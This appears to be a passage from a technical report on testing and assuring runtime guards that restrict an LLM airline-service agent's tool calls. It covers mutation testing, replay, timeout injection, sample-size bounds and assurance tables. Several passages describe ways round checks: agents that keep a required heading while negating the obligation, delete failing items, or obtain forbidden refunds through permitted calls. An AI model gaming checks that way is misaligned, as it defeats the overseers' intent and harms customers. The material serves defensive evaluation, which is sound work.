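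ReGuard has no theorem that bounds its failures in a real environment, and its measured rates apply to the simulator. ProbGuard's theorem could apply with more data, but only to the agent and the facts in the recorded runs. Either method could still help an airline that lets it add restrictions but not remove them. For example, a learned monitor might detect that a series of permitted calls usually ends with a stranded customer and send the case to an employee.

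## Testing a guard and judging its claimed guarantee

Soteria, LeanGuard and Agent-C each had zero violations in their tests, but each test counted only violations of the rules that the guard itself enforced. An airline deciding whether to trust a guard needs to know what that result measures and what other evidence to ask for.

### What zero violations means

Let *S* be the runs that break the specification and *H* the runs that break the policy the airline intended. The probability of breaking the intended policy has two parts:

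$$P(H) = P(H \cap S) + P(H \setminus S)$$

A working guard reduces the first part to zero. The second part contains cases that no written rule forbids, such as Leo's lost seat, so a count based on the specification omits them however many tasks the researchers run.

Suppose someone deletes the 24-hour rule from both the guard and the program that counts violations. The agent then cancels R2, and the count stays at zero. A guard with no rules would also score zero if the counting program had none either.

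Under the airline rules behind Soteria, the airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula He and colleagues list for this rule accepts either amount, and another formula requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent that pays $100 per passenger for a delay satisfies both formulas, so their count would miss the overpayment.

Checking for forbidden calls is still a useful test of the implementation. Sankar and colleagues say that their count of zero "holds by construction", but they also replayed every guarded run to confirm it. A single forbidden call in the replay would have meant that the guard had a bug or that the call had bypassed it.

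### Evidence that doesn't depend on the specification

Employees who know the airline's policy but haven't seen the formal rules can review a random sample of conversations and database changes and label any harm. The sample should be mostly calls that the guard allowed, because blocked calls already leave a record. Two people should label each case separately, since disagreement often points to an unclear policy.

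A second team can formalize the policy without seeing the first team's rules. The airline then runs both versions on the same traces and resolves every disagreement. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) used a hidden PDDL model in a similar way. Agents saw only a prose description of each task, while the model checked every action. The best configuration solved 78% of solvable tasks when it submitted a whole plan, but no agent solved more than 40% when acting step by step. Most failed step-by-step runs ended with a violated precondition, which a success rate alone would not have shown. The researchers generated the prose from the model, so the model was correct by definition. An airline's policy, however, exists before any model of it, and two teams can misread it in the same way.

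**Incident review.** Complaints, disputed payments and staff corrections can reveal conditions that nobody wrote down, but they arrive late and are one-sided. Leo will complain at the airport, but a customer who gets an undeserved refund probably won't, so the airline should also audit its payments.

**Model judges.** A language model can read every conversation cheaply, but its errors matter when harm is rare. In *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the judge disagreed with human annotators on 4 of 60 cases, or 6.7%. If a judge wrongly flagged harmless tasks at that rate, it would flag about 14 out of 207, making a true harm rate of 1% hard to measure. The judge for LeanGuard was also one of the models under test, so it graded its own runs. Of its 182 flags, 23 concerned the order in which an agent handled a customer's requests, which the benchmark's policy doesn't regulate.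 A judge can help choose cases for experts to review, but the experts also need a random sample of the cases it didn't flag.

The airline can also pay people to look for loopholes. *Bounded Loops* (2026) gave five AI agents the stated purpose of a check, but not the check itself, and asked them to satisfy its wording while defeating its intent. In one case, they kept a contract's required heading and negated the obligation beneath it. In several others, they deleted the item that failed the check instead of repairing it. Testers of the airline guard could try to get a forbidden refund using only permitted calls, and might find that upgrading a reservation to business class makes it eligible for cancellation.

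Whichever measure of harm the airline uses, it needs to compare the guard with one that blocks equally often at random. Blocking a tenth of all calls at random will prevent some harm, so a useful guard that blocks a tenth has to prevent more. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) likewise compares its monitor with one that abstains at random equally often.

### Deleting or weakening one rule at a time

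Passing tests are good evidence only if they would fail when a rule was missing or wrong. To check this, an engineer deletes `none_flown` from the precondition of `cancel`, runs the tests, and puts the condition back. The engineer then does the same with other changes, such as replacing 24 hours with 48 or an "and" with an "or". Software engineers call this mutation testing, and each altered version is a mutant. If every test still passes with a mutant, the tests can't detect that fault.

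The tests must do more than use every tool. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) points out that tests can cover a workflow's entire structure and still miss realistic faults. A test that cancels R1 uses the `cancel` tool, but it passes with or without the 24-hour rule. Only a test that tries to cancel something like R2 can detect that the rule has been deleted.

*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) applied this method to a system that controls agents' tool calls. All 43 tests passed on the original code. Disabling one safeguard at a time had these results:

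| Disabled safeguard | Tests that failed |
|---|---|
| Eligibility check | 15 |
| Blocking of denied calls | 4 |
| Protection after an unknown outcome | 3 |
| Projection | 2 |
| Memory of completed responses | 2 |

The tests detected all five changes, though the study says that so few mutants can't establish that the tests are adequate.

*AgentAssay* (2026) recommends changing only one component at a time, so that a failure can be traced to its cause. It also describes tests that compare two related runs and so don't require knowing the correct answer. For the airline, making a booking older should never turn a blocked cancellation into one allowed under the 24-hour rule, and adding a meal preference should not change the verdict.

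An overall pass rate is too coarse for testing a guard. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) deletes the 24-hour rule from an airline agent's instructions and counts the deletion as detected only if the pass rate falls by more than 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval that excludes zero. If only three of 50 tasks involve late cancellations, the deletion can lower the pass rate by at most six points, so it would go undetected. A guard needs a separate test for each condition, with a definite expected verdict. Even then, mutation testing can't reveal that a rule requiring Leo's consent is missing, because it only alters existing rules.

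### Replaying recorded traces

Replay tests whether the guard's record contains everything its decisions depend on. The engineer feeds recorded calls, facts and histories back into the guard and compares the new verdicts with the original ones. A different verdict on the same inputs means something unrecorded affected the decision, such as the current time or a later database value. LeanGuard passed this test on all 7,720 decisions in its guarded customer service runs.

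When the airline changes a rule, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same traces and ask the policy's owner to approve every verdict that changes. They can also replay cancellations that staff handled before the airline had an agent. If an experienced employee refused a request that the guard would allow, the employee may have known about an unwritten condition.

Replay becomes less informative after the first changed verdict, because the agent would have continued differently. It also can't supply evidence that wasn't collected. Sankar and colleagues couldn't check consent when they replayed unguarded runs, so their count of 33 forbidden calls is a minimum.

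### Changing state between the check and the call

The next test checks the assumption that the facts behind an approval still hold when the tool runs. On a copy of the airline's systems, the engineer pauses the guard just after it approves `cancel(Mia, R1)`, records that Mia has boarded, and lets the call continue. The guard fails if the database then shows a cancelled reservation with a flown flight, even if the guard's log looks correct.

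Repeating the test with a harmless change, such as a new meal preference, shows whether the guard is needlessly strict. Even a defence that seems sound in principle is worth testing. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that the combined defences of Lilienthal and Hong reduced the share of runs with this kind of flaw only from 12% to 8%.

### Injecting failed and timed-out calls

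Here the engineer tests whether the guard's record of an outcome matches what happened. For `book`, there are at least three cases to simulate:

- The request never reaches the airline.
- The airline creates the reservation, but the reply gets lost.
- The reply arrives after the agent has tried again.

In each case, the engineer counts the reservations in the database. Two reservations for one request mean the guard failed, even if every message reported success. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* describes an experiment that killed the process partway through and restarted it with the suppliers in reverse order. All 60 runs reported success, but some had carried out the same action twice.

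Tools can also return incomplete answers. Naik and colleagues tested agents on tool responses with missing fields and truncated text, as well as on login failures and rate limits. The airline guard isn't fail-closed if it allows a cancellation when the flight record has no boarding field.

### Comparing predicted and observed effects in production

A test copy never behaves exactly like the live system, so the airline has to keep checking after launch that the symbolic action model lists every outcome. It can do this by running a comparison like EffectMatch's on every call. An unexpected change, or a listed change that didn't happen, means the model is missing an outcome.

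Some changes come later, such as the overnight deletion of double bookings, so the airline should compare the records again the next morning.

When a tool's observed effects differ from the predicted ones, the guard should stop the tool and send its requests to staff. The airline also has to suspend any plan or shield that relied on the wrong prediction. It can keep using checks that didn't rely on that prediction, such as a 24-hour condition inside the database statement. Someone has to correct the model and rerun the tests before restarting the tool, because a retry might repeat the damage.

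### What a clean sample can show

Suppose experts review 207 independent tasks, as many as Soteria's test contained, and find no harm. If the true harm rate is *p*, the probability of finding none in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

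This approximation, called the rule of three, gives an upper limit of about 1.4% for 207 tasks without harm. At that rate, an airline with 10,000 such tasks a day could harm about 140 customers daily. One harmful case among the 207 would raise the limit to about 2.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without harm. These figures are not results for Soteria, because its tests had no independent labels of harm.

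Runs of the same task with different models are not independent tests of a guard. Soteria ran the same 207 tasks with four models, for a total of 828 runs. A gap in the cancellation rule would affect the same tasks with every model, so the 0.4% limit suggested by counting all 828 runs as independent is too low.

Many tasks also never test the guard, because the agent doesn't attempt anything forbidden. Without a guard, GPT-5.4-mini broke a rule in 18 of the 50 airline tasks. If only 18 tasks test the guard and it handles them all, its failure rate on such tasks could still be about 15%.

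The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble the sample, so it doesn't apply to attackers, who choose their requests to defeat the guard. Tests by skilled attackers are valuable because they can find requests that get past the guard, but a failure to find one is only weak evidence that the next attacker will fail too.

### Layered contracts with probabilities

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose combining several limited guarantees into one figure for a whole system. Their example is a care robot that visits residents' rooms:

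- The **user layer** checks the plan against the request and the policy before the robot observes its surroundings.
- The **operational layer** checks whether current conditions are ones in which the robot may work. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The **functional layer** enforces physical limits during movement, such as the force of the robot's arm.

Each layer has a contract, which states an assumption and a guarantee that holds with a certain probability. The user layer's guarantee supplies the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee supplies the functional layer's. If the layers succeed with probabilities *p<sub>U</sub>*, *p<sub>O</sub>* and *p<sub>F</sub>*, then

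$$P(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2$$

however the failures are related. A more informative formula uses conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \cdot p_{O\mid U} \cdot p_{F\mid U,O}$$

Here *p<sub>O|U</sub>* is the probability that the operational layer succeeds when the user layer has succeeded, and the last factor is conditional on both succeeding. With illustrative values of 95%, 90% and 92%, the first formula gives a guarantee of 77%. With conditional values of 94% and 96%, the second gives 85.7%. A weak layer is hard to compensate for. If the operational layer falls from 90% to 75%, the first guarantee falls from 77% to 62%, and raising both other layers to 99% brings it back only to 73%.

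Another of the paper's formulas is wrong. It is meant to be a lower bound that accounts for how often pairs of layers fail together, but in the example it gives 83.0%, which is higher than the exact value of 82.6% calculated from the same inputs. The formula is an upper bound because it omits the final step, which subtracts the cases where all three layers fail. Adding only two of the three pairs would give a valid lower bound of 81%. The example's inputs are also inconsistent, since two exact formulas give 82.6% and 85.7% for what should be one system.

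An airline could still use the first formula. Suppose the written rules cover 99% of forbidden requests, the guard has the right facts for 98% of them, and the software carries out the verdict correctly for 99.9% of them. Then the system handles at least 96.9% of forbidden requests correctly, even if the failures are related.

Estimating the inputs is the hard part. Each step of an agent's trace depends on earlier steps, so 1,000 calls from ten conversations may provide little more evidence than ten independent observations. Errors also add up, so if each of three estimates might be two points too high, their total might be six points too high. If each estimate has a 95% confidence interval, the confidence that all three intervals hold could be as low as 85%. Bensalem and colleagues list statistical methods that tolerate some dependence, but none yet handles dependent steps, several layers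 and a shared language model at once.

Bensalem and colleagues say that a company must also estimate the probabilities again, from new traces, when it replaces the language model. The guard's own checks would still work, but the rate of harm from allowed calls could rise because a new agent may try combinations that the old one never did. For gradual changes, the researchers suggest contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to how far their assumptions fail. This requires a way to measure how far the assumptions fail, and nobody has one for the meaning of requests and plans.

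### An assurance table for the airline

A single percentage would hide which parts of the airline's case rest on a proof, a test or a sample. An assurance table keeps the claims separate. Each one needs an owner with the authority to switch off the tools that depend on it, and an event that voids it until someone has collected new evidence. A completed table for the airline guard could look like this:

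| Claim | Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Event that voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never cancels a flown booking or one older than 24 hours | The booking and flight records are accurate | Tests fail when either condition is deleted, and state-change tests find no forbidden cancellation | Database team | Someone changes the update statement, or the records prove wrong |
| Every change by the agent passes through the guard | Only the guard holds the passwords for tools that change data | Password audit, and attempts to reach the database from the agent's machine fail | Security team | The agent gets a new tool, password or helper agent |
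| The rules match the airline's policy | Staff have stated every condition that matters | Two separate specifications agree after review, and experts have labelled a sample of allowed calls | Head of customer policy | The policy changes, or a permitted call causes harm |
| Nobody loses a seat on a shared booking without agreeing | Each passenger's login identifies that person | Tests with missing, reused and withdrawn consent all block the call | Accounts team | The consent screen changes, or someone steals an account |
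| A lost reply never causes a second booking or refund | The booking and payment services honour idempotency keys | Timeout tests find exactly one booking or payment | Payments team | A duplicate appears, or a service changes how it handles keys |
| `cancel` changes only what its model lists | The change log is complete | Comparison after every call and again the next morning | Database team | The first unlisted change |
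| A customer switching flights holds a booking when sales close | The shield's model includes every outcome and outside change, and its fallback works | Review of the model with booking staff, and tests with full flights and service failures | Booking team | An outcome or outside change that the model rules out |
| Allowed calls cause harm in at most 1.4% of ordinary tasks, at 95% confidence | The sampled tasks are independent and resemble future ones, and the labels are correct | Experts find no harm in 207 randomly chosen tasks | Customer service audit | A new model or tool, a change in customers' requests, or signs of an attack |
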